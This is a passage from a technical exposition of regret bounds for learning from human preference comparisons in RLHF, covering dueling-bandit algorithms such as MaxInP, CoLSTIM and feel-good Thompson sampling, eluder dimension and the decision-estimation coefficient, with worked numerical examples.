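The loss in reward can be far larger than the difference in win rates if the learner compares its response with something other than the best one. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more often the best response would beat a third response, y′, than the learner's response does. Suppose the best response has reward 2, the learner's has 0, and y′ has −10. Both beat y′ almost every time, so their win rates differ by only 0.00004, although the learner loses 2 units of reward. A strong enough y′ avoids the problem. Chen and colleagues prove that if the learner's response is at most 1 unit better than y′, its loss in reward is at most 20 R_max times the difference in win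 rates.

### Regret with a penalty for moving away

So far the ideal policy has been one that always gives the best response. Developers usually train toward a different ideal. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, note that RLHF often damages abilities that the model had before, so practitioners add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a prompt x, the combined objective is

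J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r*(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref). It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The weight β sets how much to subtract from the reward for a given divergence.

The policy that maximizes J has an exact formula. Since r* equals β log e^(r*/β), the two sums combine into one:

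J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) e^(r*(x, y)/β))].

The product in the denominator would be a policy if its values added up to one. Dividing by their total, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) e^(r*(x, y)/β), makes it one:

π*_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r*(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

With this definition, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*_β).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero. The best policy is therefore π*_β, which multiplies each reference probability by e^(r*/β) and rescales the results.

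KL-regularized regret is the shortfall in J compared with π*_β, summed over the rounds. The last formula shows that playing a policy π for one round adds β KL(π ‖ π*_β) to the regret, an identity that Kang also uses. Online-to-batch conversion still works, because the divergence of an averaged policy is at most the average of the divergences.

In the wine stain example, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives A, B and C a third each, the weights e², e and 1 normalize to probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These equal the shares of people who would pick each answer from all three, because both formulas use the same exponentials. The expected reward is 1.575, 0.425 less than the reward for always answering A.

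| Policy | Plain regret per round | KL-regularized regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| The KL-regularized optimum | 0.425 | 0 |
| Always A | 0 | 0.408 |
| The reference policy | 1 | 0.309 |

After 10,000 rounds, the policy in the first row has lost about 4,250 units of plain reward but has no KL-regularized regret. In the other two rows, a learner that always gives the best answer does worse on the regularized measure than one that has learned nothing, because at β = 1 the penalty for never giving B or C is large. The two measures conflict less as the penalty gets weaker. The regularized optimum loses 0.149 units of plain reward per round at β = 0.5 and about 0.00005 at β = 0.1.

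An uneven reference policy can make the conflict much worse. In the earlier example of the six-year-old who asked why the sky is blue, the supervised model wrote the best of its three responses only 0.1% of the time. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 from worst to best, the regularized optimum at β = 1 gives the best response a probability of 0.5%. A learner that knew every reward exactly could therefore have no KL-regularized regret and still almost never give the child the best answer.

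Two bounds with different growth rates may therefore describe different losses. Zhao and colleagues prove a KL-regularized regret bound that grows like log T, while Wu and colleagues point to the standard result that plain regret must grow at least like √T in the worst case. The logarithmic bound doesn't improve on the √T limit, because it compares the learner with a randomized policy that may itself lose plain reward in every round. Logarithmic growth also requires a strong enough KL penalty. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows that for K options without prompts, KL-regularized regret must grow like √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, once β falls below about √(K/T). For nine options and 10,000 rounds, that threshold is about 0.03. Kang uses another measure, temperature-zero regret, which judges only the response that the learned reward ranks highest.

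KL-regularized regret is the right measure if the penalty reflects something the developer wants, such as keeping the model's other abilities. If the penalty is only there to keep training stable, the developer would also want to know the regret without it.

### Counting labels

None of these measures includes the number of questions people must answer. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that regret depends on which options the learner compares, whereas a count of comparisons treats them all equally. Asking somebody to compare A with A uses one label and adds no regret, but the learner gains nothing from it. Comparing B with C also uses one label and adds 1.5 units of average regret, but it may provide the information the learner needs.

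Regret and the number of labels can also differ because the learner doesn't have to ask for a judgment in every round. Ji and colleagues' algorithm shows two responses each time but requests a judgment only if it is uncertain enough about the difference in their rewards. For a linear reward model with d features, let Δ be the smallest gap in reward between the best response to a prompt and any worse one. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound on regret is proportional to d²/Δ and their bound on the number of labels to d²/Δ². Halving Δ therefore doubles the regret bound and quadruples the label bound. If the same algorithm asked every time, it would use T labels over T rounds. Ji and colleagues measure regret and labels separately, while some earlier work subtracts a fixed penalty per label from the reward. That gives a single number to optimize, but somebody has to decide how many units of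 reward a label is worth.

A limit on the number of labels implies a limit on regret measured in votes. Suppose a learner needs N comparisons to find the best option with probability at least 1 − 1/T, and then shows only the option it chose. Each round adds at most half a vote of regret, so the search adds at most N/2. A wrong final choice could add up to T/2, but it happens with probability at most 1/T, so it adds at most 1/2 to the expected regret.

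### Live users and paid annotators

If the responses go to real users, cumulative regret is the natural measure. It should be average or strong regret if both responses affect the user, and something close to weak regret if the user can ignore the worse one.

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, argue for simple regret when the annotators are paid and work in a laboratory, because rating two bad responses harms no one. This overlooks responses that are disturbing to read, but it seems right for ordinary tasks. Their learner picks all its comparisons before seeing any judgments, because they consider it impractical to wait for each judgment before choosing the next pair. They also reject the stricter goal of identifying the single best response, because two responses may be almost equally good, and separating them would take a huge number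 of labels for almost no gain.

Scheid and colleagues define simple regret as the loss on the worst prompt in the dataset, whereas the averaging argument above bounds the mean loss over prompts. A policy that is perfect on 999 of 1,000 prompts and loses 2 units on the other has a mean loss of 0.002 and a worst-case loss of 2. The mean is a reasonable summary when mistakes are harmless, but it could hide a rare prompt on which the model gives dangerous advice.

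Even a developer who counted the losses in the laboratory would usually have reason to explore heavily. Suppose a labeling campaign loses 2 units in each of 10,000 rounds, for a total of 20,000. If the finished model then answers ten million prompts, reducing its average loss by 0.01 per prompt avoids a total loss of 100,000 units.

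## How small can regret be when value is linear in known features?

The bounds in this section use the linear reward model introduced earlier:

r*(x, y) = θ*·φ(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is the list of d known features and θ* is the list of d unknown weights. The learner has to estimate only these d weights, however many responses there are. Its regret can therefore be kept to order d√T, times a factor that depends on how strongly one response can be preferred to another.

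The wine stain example needs only two features. The first is 1 if a response gives steps that work and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the response is padded and 0 otherwise. Responses A, B and C are then (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the weights θ* = (2, −1) give them the same rewards as before, 2, 1 and 0. For language models, Li, Qian and colleagues remove the last layer of a pretrained model and use that layer's inputs as the features. With Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, d is 4,096.

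In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that y beats y′ is σ(θ*·z), where z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) is the difference between their features. Each comparison therefore gives information about the weights θ* only along z. Comparing A with B gives z = (0, −1), so it tests only the weight on padding, while comparing A with C tests only the weight on working steps.

### The maximum-informative-pair method

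Saha (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, gives an algorithm for this problem called Maximum-Informative-Pair, or MaxInP. Each prompt comes with a list of K possible responses. The learner starts by showing random pairs until its comparisons cover every direction of the feature space. After that, each round has four steps:

1. The learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood to all the comparisons so far. Call the result θ̂.
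2. It works out how uncertain each reward difference is. For this it keeps a matrix V, the sum of z_s z_sᵀ over all past comparisons s. The uncertainty of a pair with feature difference z is u(z) = √(zᵀV⁻¹z). If there were only one feature and n comparisons had tested it, u would be 1/√n, so u shrinks like a standard error. With high probability, the estimate of every reward difference is off by at most ρu(z), where the theory supplies the multiplier ρ. The weights that fit within these margins form the confidence region.
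3. It drops every response that can no longer be the best. A response stays if, against each rival, its estimated advantage plus ρu(z) is positive.
4. Among the responses that remain, it shows the two whose difference has the largest u(z), records the person's choice and adds zzᵀ to V.

Suppose the learner has compared A with B 100 times and A with C four times, its estimated weights happen to be exactly right, and ρ is 5. Its position is then:

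| Pair | Estimated reward difference | Uncertainty u | Margin of error, 5u |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.51 | 2.55 |

Even with the whole margin in its favor, B is 0.5 behind A, so the learner drops it. C has a lower estimated reward than B, but its margin is wider, and it could still be 0.5 better than A, so the learner shows A and C. After three more comparisons of that pair, the margin falls to 1.9, and if the estimate hasn't changed, the learner drops C too. From then on, it shows A as both answers to this question.

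Step 3 is optimistic, meaning that it treats uncertain responses as if they were as good as the data allow. Without this step, the learner would keep showing the most uncertain of all pairs, however bad both responses were. That is reasonable with paid annotators, and Li, Qian and colleagues use such a rule for training, but it would serve live users badly.

Saha points out that an ordinary bandit algorithm fails if it is run on pairs with "the first response won" as the reward. The pair most likely to earn that reward is the best response against the worst, so the algorithm would settle on showing A with C and have an average regret of 1 in every round.

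### Why regret grows like √T

The proof in Saha's appendix bounds the loss in each round by the uncertainty of the pair shown, then shows that these uncertainties can't stay large. It assumes that every feature vector has norm at most 1. We also suppose that the margins in step 2 hold in every round.

Under that assumption, the learner never drops the best response y*. The true reward of y* is at least as high as any other response's, and the estimated difference in reward is off by at most ρu, so that estimate plus ρu can't be negative.

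Now take either of the two responses shown, y. Because y survived step 3, its estimated reward is at most ρu behind that of y*, where u is the uncertainty of this pair. The estimate may itself be wrong by ρu, so the true loss is at most 2ρu. Both y and y* were available in step 4, and the learner chose the most uncertain pair, so u is at most u_t, the uncertainty of the pair it showed. This gives

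loss in round t ≤ 2ρu_t.

A round can therefore have large regret only if the learner is very uncertain about the pair, and in that case it learns a lot from the person's answer.

The next step is to add up the squares of the uncertainties. If there is one feature and every comparison tests it equally, u_t² is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the sum is about log T. With d features, the determinant of V does the bookkeeping. Adding a comparison multiplies the determinant by exactly 1 + u_t². The determinant is at least 1 after the random rounds, and it can't exceed (4T/d)^d after T rounds because each z has length at most 2. Taking logarithms,

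Σ_t log(1 + u_t²) ≤ d log(4T/d).

Since u_t² is at most 4 after the random rounds, log(1 + u_t²) is at least 0.4u_t². The squares therefore add up to at most 2.5d log(4T/d), which is on the order of log T per feature.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on the uncertainties themselves, because the sum of T numbers is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares:

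Σ_t u_t ≤ √(2.5dT log(4T/d)).

Multiplying by 2ρ and adding the regret from the random rounds bounds the total regret. We still need to determine the size of ρ, which depends on κ.

Let o_s be 1 if the first response won comparison s and 0 if it lost. The maximum-likelihood weights satisfy Σ_s (o_s − σ(θ̂·z_s))z_s = 0. Each result o_s is the true probability σ(θ*·z_s) plus a random error ε_s, so

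Σ_s [σ(θ̂·z_s) − σ(θ*·z_s)]z_s = Σ_s ε_s z_s.

Each bracket on the left is the error in a reward difference times a slope of σ. This slope is at least 1/κ, provided the range that defines κ covers both the fitted and the true weights. The right side is accumulated noise. On the scale set by V, its size is about √(d log T) with high probability, even though the learner picks each pair based on earlier answers. A reward error could be κ times as large as this noise, so ρ is of order κ√(d log T).

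Regret is therefore of order κd√T log T. One factor of √d comes from the margin of error and the other from the number of directions the learner has to explore.

### What the bound is worth in numbers

The table below shows the bound for ten features, leaving out constants and logarithms. The right-hand columns use κ = 9.5, the value for a reward range of 2.

| Rounds T | d√T | Average per round | κd√T | Average per round |
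|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 9,500 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 95,000 | 0.095 |

With a reward range of 10, κ is about 22,000, and the bound is uninformative for about the first 480 million rounds because it exceeds the most the learner could lose.

Because of its constants, Saha's theorem is much more informative about how regret grows than about how large it will be. Rewards in her setting lie between 0 and 1, so regret over 10,000 rounds can't exceed 10,000. But even with κ at its minimum of 4, her full formula gives a bound of about 30,000 for those rounds, at 90% confidence and without counting the random rounds at the start. For a million rounds, the bound is about 490,000, or 0.49 per round.

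The d√T bound is weaker still with a language model's features. When d is 4,096, d√T falls below T only after d², or 16.8 million, rounds. Yet OpenAI's contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, which makes at most 1.2 million pairs, and the resulting reward model was clearly useful. Presumably the features of real responses vary mostly in a few directions, or real problems are far from the worst case.

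### What no learner can beat

A lower bound is an amount of regret that is unavoidable, in the sense that every algorithm has at least that much expected regret on some problem.

Saha proves a lower bound on regret by reduction. An algorithm for duels can also be used when each response returns a noisy numerical score. We try both responses it picks and report which scored higher. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the difference between two noise terms is logistic, so the algorithm receives Bradley-Terry feedback. Learning from duels therefore can't be easier than learning from scores, and a known lower bound for scores also applies to duels. For lists of K responses and T ≥ d², regret must grow at least in proportion to √(dT) in the worst case. Saha also shows that the √(dT) limit remains if people pick a favorite from a larger set instead of a pair.

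This limit is smaller than MaxInP's d√T by a factor of √d, and whether the gap can be closed depends on the number of responses. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) proves a lower bound of order d√T when the available features fill the whole unit ball in every round. The bound holds when T is at least both d and 72d²/B², where B is the maximum length of the weight vector. So with unlimited responses, d√T is the best possible rate up to κ and logarithmic factors.

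For a finite list of K responses, a second algorithm of Saha's achieves regret of √(dT log K), again leaving out κ and powers of log T. MaxInP needs margins that hold in every direction at once, which is why ρ contains √d. With K responses, only the differences between them matter, and the margin for one fixed difference is much smaller. But this smaller margin is valid only if the answers are independent, and an adaptive learner's choices depend on earlier answers. Saha therefore sorts the comparisons into about log T stages, so that the results within a stage don't affect which comparisons go into it. At stage s, the learner shows any pair whose margin is above 2^−s. When no such pair remains, it drops the responses that trail by more than 2^−s and moves to the next stage.

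The two rates agree when K is about 2^d, because log K is then proportional to d. The table compares the rates for K = 9, the number of responses in OpenAI's largest rankings, and K = 10^94, the number of possible twenty-word sentences. Each entry omits constants and the factor √T.

| Bound | d = 10 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| √(d log K), K = 9 | 4.7 | 95 |
| √(d log K), K = 10^94 | 47 | 942 |
| d, for any number of responses | 10 | 4,096 |

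A short list is a large advantage when there are thousands of features. But the staged method has to go through the whole list each time, which is impossible for 10^94 sentences. Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022) also left the method out of their simulations in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, because algorithms of this type tend to perform poorly in simulations.

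Bengs and colleagues also show that counting only the better of the two responses doesn't help in the worst case. This weak regret must grow at least like √(dT) if the feature vectors have length at most 1, and at least like d√T if each feature can be anywhere between −1 and 1. These bounds are compatible with Chen and Frazier's result that weak regret can stay below a fixed limit, because that result is for a fixed problem, in which the best option leads by a fixed amount. A worst-case lower bound allows the lead to shrink toward zero as T grows.

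The remaining difference between the upper and lower bounds is mainly κ, which appears only in the upper bounds. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) moves κ out of the leading term, with a bound of d√T + κd³, up to logarithmic factors, for a single fixed set of responses. With d = 10 and κ = 9.5, the second term is larger for about the first 900,000 rounds. A later section explains how to remove such factors.

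### Other ways to pick the pair

MaxInP has to check every pair of surviving responses in every round, and it does not use the responses' estimated quality. Later methods change one or both of these properties.

The rule of Ben Yahmed and colleagues scores each pair directly, by adding the estimated rewards of the two responses and the uncertainty of their difference. Li, Zhao and Gu tested a linear version called MaxPairUCB. In the wine-stain example, with the same margins as before, A with C scores 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 and A with A scores 4 + 0 = 4, so the learner shows A and C. The learner switches to A and A once the margin for A and C falls below 2, which is also when MaxInP switches.

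CoLSTIM, the method of Bengs and colleagues, picks the two responses one after the other. It adds random noise to each response's estimated reward, with more noise for more uncertain responses, and picks the response with the highest total first. The noise imitates a person who perceives each response slightly inaccurately. The second pick is the response with the highest optimistic estimate of its chance of beating the first. This takes two passes through the list instead of checking every pair. With 50 responses and ten features, choosing pairs took about 7 seconds per run with CoLSTIM and about 160 with MaxInP.

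CoLSTIM's regret is of order d√T log T. It improves to √(dT) log T if the comparisons keep adding information in every direction of the feature space at a steady rate, which depends on the prompts that arrive and which the learner can't guarantee. The proof allows the noise in the first pick to be arbitrarily small, in which case the first response is essentially the current best guess and all the exploration comes from the second. The method also covers links other than the logistic one, but it needs a finite list of responses because each gets its own noise.

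Thompson sampling uses no explicit margins. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible weights, draws a set of weights from it at random, and acts as if they were true. In Li, Zhao and Gu's version for duels, the learner makes two independent draws and shows the response with the highest value under each. The two responses often differ while the learner is unsure, which makes the comparison informative, and they are the same more often as it becomes more certain.

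Ordinary Thompson sampling can do badly in the worst case. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces this to a lack of optimism and adds a term that makes weights more probable if they predict a high best reward. Li, Zhao and Gu adapt this "feel-good" term to duels. For each past round, weights θ now gain probability in proportion to

max over y′ of θ·[φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y_other)],

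where y_other is the response that the other draw selected. Subtracting that response's reward suits comparisons, which reveal only differences. Their proof also depends on the independence of the two draws. Because the weights behind one response have no influence on the other, the troublesome cross terms disappear.

The resulting bound on expected regret is 10e^B d√T, up to logarithms. B also limits the magnitude of any reward, so the reward range is 2B and e^B is about √κ. Ben Yahmed and colleagues list this method with a full factor of κ, but the explicit constant in the theorem is smaller. The method also works with an unlimited number of possible responses, as long as the learner can find the one that maximizes a given reward. However, the distribution is hard to sample from. Li, Zhao and Gu approximate sampling by taking many small gradient steps with added noise, and their theorem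 doesn't account for the approximation error.

Variance-aware methods have smaller regret bounds when judgments are consistent. If a response wins with probability p, the result has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 when 99% of people agree. Di and colleagues (2023) keep sets of surviving responses in layers, sorted by how uncertain the estimates are. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give the regret bound as order κd√(Σ_t v_t) + κ²d, where v_t is the variance in round t. If 99% of people agreed on every comparison, the leading term would be about five times smaller than with even splits.

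That improvement is hard to get in the Bradley-Terry model. People split almost evenly between two responses with nearly equal rewards, so a learner that has learned to choose good responses sees nearly the maximum variance in each round. With a reward range of 2, the variance never falls below 0.105, so the leading term can shrink by at most a third. The extra κ²d term also makes the bound worse when preferences are very lopsided.

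The simulations don't settle which rule is best. Saha found that MaxInP beat older methods in tests with ten features and 50 responses. With the same numbers of features and responses, Bengs and colleagues found it only slightly better than choosing at random, while CoLSTIM did well even when its noise had the wrong distribution. But they had to guess the settings for MaxInP because Saha hadn't reported hers. Li, Zhao and Gu did tune the competing methods, and feel-good sampling still had the lowest regret over 2,500 rounds. It also did well without the feel-good term, which may therefore matter more for the proof than in ordinary problems. Ben Yahmed and colleagues found that their own rule did better than MaxInP, CoLSTIM and feel-good sampling. In each paper the new method did best, on artificial features and with judgments that follow the assumed model exactly.

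A plausible reason for MaxInP's poor results is that its margin contains κ, which makes it very conservative. The algorithm therefore keeps bad responses as candidates long after the data have all but ruled them out. Experimenters usually shrink the margin by hand, which improves results but loses the guarantee.

### Updating without going back over the record

If these methods refit the weights to the entire record after each judgment, the learner has to store every comparison and do more work each round, so the total work grows like T² log T. Bengs and colleagues replaced the full fit with single gradient steps in their experiments and saw little difference in regret, but their theorem doesn't cover that version.

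Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) give a one-pass method that does have a guarantee. It keeps only the current weights θ_t and a matrix H. When a new comparison arrives with feature difference z_t and result o_t, the update is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − step × H⁻¹[σ(θ_t·z_t) − o_t]z_t,

after which the learner moves the weights back into the allowed range if they have left it. The bracket is the error in the prediction. If the learner gave the first response a 73% chance and it won, the bracket is −0.27 and the weights change a little. If it lost, the bracket is 0.73 and they change almost three times as much in the opposite direction. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the changes smaller in directions that the learner has already tested thoroughly. It can then discard the comparison.

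The bound is also better because of the matrix H. MaxInP's matrix V weights all comparisons equally, so MaxInP multiplies the margin by κ to account for uninformative ones, which treats every comparison as if it were as uninformative as the worst possible one. H weights each comparison by the information it carries, measured by the slope of σ at the predicted difference, so a comparison with a predictable winner counts for far less than an even one.

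With this weighting, the margin multiplier is of order √d and does not depend on κ. H may be as small as V/κ, but each uncertainty involves the square root of the inverse matrix, so it grows by a factor of at most √κ. The learner picks pairs as in MaxInP, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The regret is of order d√(κT).

This reduces a factor of 9.5 to 3.1 when the reward range is 2, and a factor of 22,000 to about 150 when the range is 10. With a range of 10, ten features and a million rounds, the new bound is about 1.5 million, well under the 10 million that the learner could lose. The older bound is 220 million, which exceeds that maximum loss.

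Time and storage per round no longer depend on the number of rounds, but they still depend on the number of features. With d = 4,096, H has 16.8 million entries, so Li, Qian and colleagues used approximations that avoid computing it in full. In a test with 6,400 actively chosen comparisons, their method took 1,489 seconds to train a reward model on features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while maximum likelihood took 4,982 seconds. Their accuracies were similar, at 70.4% and 69.8% respectively.

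### When the best response has a clear lead

The √T rate is for the worst case, in which the best response may be only slightly better than the next. If, for every prompt, each response is either the best or at least Δ worse than the best, the proof for MaxInP gives a much stronger result with little extra work.

The loss of either response in round t is at most 2ρu_t. With a gap of Δ, any nonzero loss is at least Δ, so the loss is zero whenever 2ρu_t < Δ. Only rounds with u_t ≥ Δ/(2ρ) can add regret. Each of these rounds contributes at least Δ²/(4ρ²) to the sum of squared uncertainties, which is about d log T, so there are at most about 4ρ²d log T/Δ² of them. Since ρ² is proportional to d, this number is of order d²/Δ², ignoring κ and logarithms.

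The learner needs a judgment only in these rounds. In all others, both responses are already known to be the best available, so the number of labels is also of order d²/Δ².

To bound the regret, note that in a round with 2ρu_t ≥ Δ, the loss is at most

2ρu_t ≤ (2ρu_t)²/Δ.

Adding this up over the rounds gives 4ρ²/Δ times the sum of squared uncertainties, which is of order d²/Δ. Both bounds have the same form as those of Ji and colleagues' algorithm, mentioned earlier. For ten features:

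| Gap Δ | Regret, d²/Δ | Labels, d²/Δ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Apart from logarithms, neither the regret bound d²/Δ nor the number of labels d²/Δ² grows with T. With d = 10 and a gap of 0.1, the regret bound is 1,000 whether the system runs for ten thousand rounds or a billion, while d√T would reach about 316,000 after a billion. The gap-dependent bound is smaller than d√T once T exceeds d²/Δ². This is consistent with the lower bounds, because their hardest problems have gaps that shrink as T grows. If Δ is d/√T, then d²/Δ equals d√T.

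A fixed gap is plausible for a short list of distinct options, such as the six ranking methods in a search engine, but much less so for all the answers a language model could write. Rewording one sentence of the best answer usually gives another that is almost as good, so Δ is close to zero and the label bound is very large. Δ is also the smallest gap over all prompts, so a single prompt with two nearly equal answers is enough to make the guarantee useless.

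## How far do the guarantees extend to complex rewards and multi-step tasks?

The linear bounds depend on d, the number of unknown weights. A neural reward model can have billions of weights, and with a billion of them, d√T exceeds T for the first 10^18 rounds. Guarantees for such models need a different measure of how much there is to learn. Existing measures give √T regret for any class of reward functions, but they can be extremely large for neural networks. Tasks in which one action changes what comes next are even harder.

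### The eluder dimension

Suppose the learner has a set of candidate reward functions, one of which is true, and already knows the rewards of a few responses. Trying a new response can teach the learner something only if the candidates that fit those known rewards disagree about the new one. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, is the length of the longest sequence of responses in which no response's reward can be worked out from the rewards of those before it.

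Wang and colleagues use the following definition. A response y_i is ε-independent of the earlier responses if there are two candidates r and r′ with

√(Σ_{j<i} (r(y_j) − r′(y_j))²) ≤ ε and |r(y_i) − r′(y_i)| ≥ ε.

A response is ε′-independent of earlier responses if two candidate reward functions can nearly agree on all the earlier ones but differ by more than ε′ on the new one. The eluder dimension at tolerance ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every response is ε′-independent of the ones before it, for some single ε′ ≥ ε.

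In the wine-stain example, the linear model has two features, working steps and padding. The reward of A fixes the first weight, and the reward of B then fixes the second. After that, the remaining candidates agree on the reward of every response. In general, a linear model with d features has an eluder dimension of about d, up to a logarithmic factor.

Now suppose there are 1,000 responses and at most one of them is good. One candidate function gives every response a reward of 0, and each of the other 1,000 gives a reward of 1 to a different response and 0 to the rest. If the learner finds that the first 500 responses have reward 0, any one of the other 500 could still have reward 1. Even after 999 rewards of 0, the last response could have either reward, so the eluder dimension is at least 1,000.

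The second class is much harder to explore than the linear class, even though it contains only 1,001 candidates and the linear class contains infinitely many. Regret bounds for general rewards therefore use both the eluder dimension and the logarithm of the number of candidates, which limits how easily the learner can mistake noise for a pattern. For an infinite class, theorists replace the number of candidates with the covering number, which is how many candidates it takes to approximate all the others closely.

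Comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant, so Wang and colleagues add an unknown constant to every candidate reward function. For linear rewards, this is like adding one more feature. For other classes, the dimension could grow much more. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, their bound allows a dimension of 100 to grow to 10,000, before multiplying by a constant of 216.

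### Why neural networks can be so hard

Even a tiny neural network can make a single good response hard to find among many bad ones. A ReLU unit, a common building block, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, subtracts a threshold, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With a high enough threshold, the output is positive only for inputs that point in nearly the same direction as the unit's weights. A space of 4,096 dimensions, the number of features in the Llama example, contains more than 10^100 directions spaced far enough apart that a unit tuned to one of them outputs 0 on all the others, and the good response could lie in any of these directions.

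The difficulty comes partly from the problem itself, not only from the eluder dimension. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) lists a lower bound of order 2^d for learning a single ReLU unit with d inputs. That is about a thousand rounds for ten inputs and 10^30 for a hundred.

People's preferences are presumably not like this. An excellent answer usually has similar answers that are nearly as good, which help the learner find it. But a guarantee that covers every function a network can represent must also cover the ones that are hardest to learn. A useful bound for neural reward models must therefore assume more than that some network can represent people's preferences.

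### A regret bound for any class of rewards

The main theorem of Ben Yahmed and colleagues applies to any bounded class of reward functions. Their learner fits a reward function r̂ by maximum likelihood and keeps every candidate whose total loss on the record is close to that of r̂. For two responses y and y′, let ω(y, y′) be the largest disagreement among these candidates about the difference in reward. As in the linear case, the learner shows the pair with the highest

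r̂(y) + r̂(y′) + ω(y, y′).

A short argument shows why this works. Let y* be the best response, and suppose the true reward function is among the candidates that the learner has kept. Since the learner chose y and y′ over the pair y* and y′,

r̂(y*) − r̂(y) ≤ ω(y, y′) − ω(y*, y′).

The true lead of y* over y is at most this estimated lead plus ω(y*, y). The same steps bound the lead of y* over y′. Adding the two bounds cancels every term that contains y* and leaves 2ω(y, y′), so the average regret of the round is at most ω(y, y′). As in the linear proof, a round can have large regret only if the learner is very uncertain about the pair it shows, and the eluder dimension limits how often that can happen.

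Let D be the eluder dimension and N the covering number. Leaving out constants and logarithms of T, the theorem gives

regret ≤ √(T D log N) + κ D² log N.

D here is a modified version that weights each prediction error by the slope of the link function. Ben Yahmed and colleagues needed it because earlier work had shown that the standard version grows with κ. In their bound, κ appears only in the second term, which doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors. The first term uses the slope at the best possible pair, which is the best response compared with itself. That pair's reward difference is 0, where the logistic function is steepest.

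They conclude that learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. That fairly describes the first term, but the second can remain larger for a long time. With 1,000 responses of which at most one is good, D is about 1,000, log N is about 7 and κ is about 5, so the second term is about 35 million. A learner that compared every response with a fixed one 300 times would very probably find the good one within 300,000 comparisons.

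The theorem also assumes realizability, the Bradley-Terry model and a single fixed set of responses, so it doesn't cover prompts. In every round, the rule has to search all the plausible reward functions and all pairs of responses, and nobody has an efficient way to do this for general reward classes.

### Kernel and neural reward models

For kernel models, which lie between linear models and arbitrary functions in flexibility, the maximum information gain, G, replaces d. G measures how much T well-chosen comparisons could reveal about the reward. G grows slowly with T if the kernel allows only very smooth functions and faster if it allows rough ones.

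Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that both D and log N are of order G for kernel models, so their regret bound becomes G√T + κG³. They compare it with three earlier results. Xu and colleagues (2024) had a bound of (GT)^(3/4), which is smaller than T only if G³ is smaller than T. Pásztor and colleagues (2024) had a bound of κ²G√T, which grows more slowly in T, but κ² is almost 500 million when the reward range is 10. Kayal and colleagues (2025) then removed κ by collecting comparisons in phases.

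For neural networks, Verma and colleagues prove a bound of order κd̃√T, where d̃ is an effective dimension. The proof requires an extremely wide network, in which training moves each weight only slightly from its random starting value, so the output changes almost linearly with the weights. The network then behaves like a linear model with a huge number of fixed features, and d̃ is roughly the number of those features that matter for the data.

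This assumption removes much of what makes neural networks useful, because the network keeps the features it started with instead of learning new ones. The theorem is therefore closer to a result about kernels than about the reward models developers train.

In simulations with 30 responses and 2,000 rounds, Ben Yahmed and colleagues' method had lower regret than two neural methods from Verma and colleagues. On a kernel problem, it did about as well as the method of Kayal and colleagues. A language model has far more than 30 responses to choose from, so we can't tell from these tests whether any of the methods would work at that scale.

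### The decision-estimation coefficient

A small eluder dimension is enough for low regret, but it isn't necessary. Foster, Kakade and colleagues wanted a measure that gives lower bounds as well as upper ones. Their decision-estimation coefficient is the value of a game. The learner has a guess M̄ about how the world works and picks a probability distribution p over its possible decisions. An opponent then picks the true model M. The coefficient is

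dec_γ = min over p, max over M, of E[regret of a under M − γ D_H²(M(a), M̄(a))],

where a is a decision drawn from p, and the guess M̄ is the one that makes the value largest. D_H² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how differently the observations are distributed under the two models. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and at most 2. The number γ sets how much regret the learner will accept in exchange for information. If the coefficient is small, the learner can always find decisions that either cost little or help to show that its guess is wrong.

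Chen, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients*, turn this into a regret bound. For a finite set of candidate models, their algorithm has regret of at most

T dec_γ + 10γ log(number of models / δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a bandit with K unrelated arms and numerical payoffs, the coefficient is of order K/γ. A larger γ makes the first term smaller and the second larger, and the best compromise gives regret of order √(KT log(number of models)). Foster, Kakade and colleagues prove a lower bound from a local version of the coefficient, which considers only models close to the guess. It isn't always exact: for linear rewards it gives √(dT), although the optimal rate with unlimited responses is d√T.

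With comparison feedback, the decision is a pair of responses and the observation is a single choice between them. The table shows how informative that choice is for three pairs.

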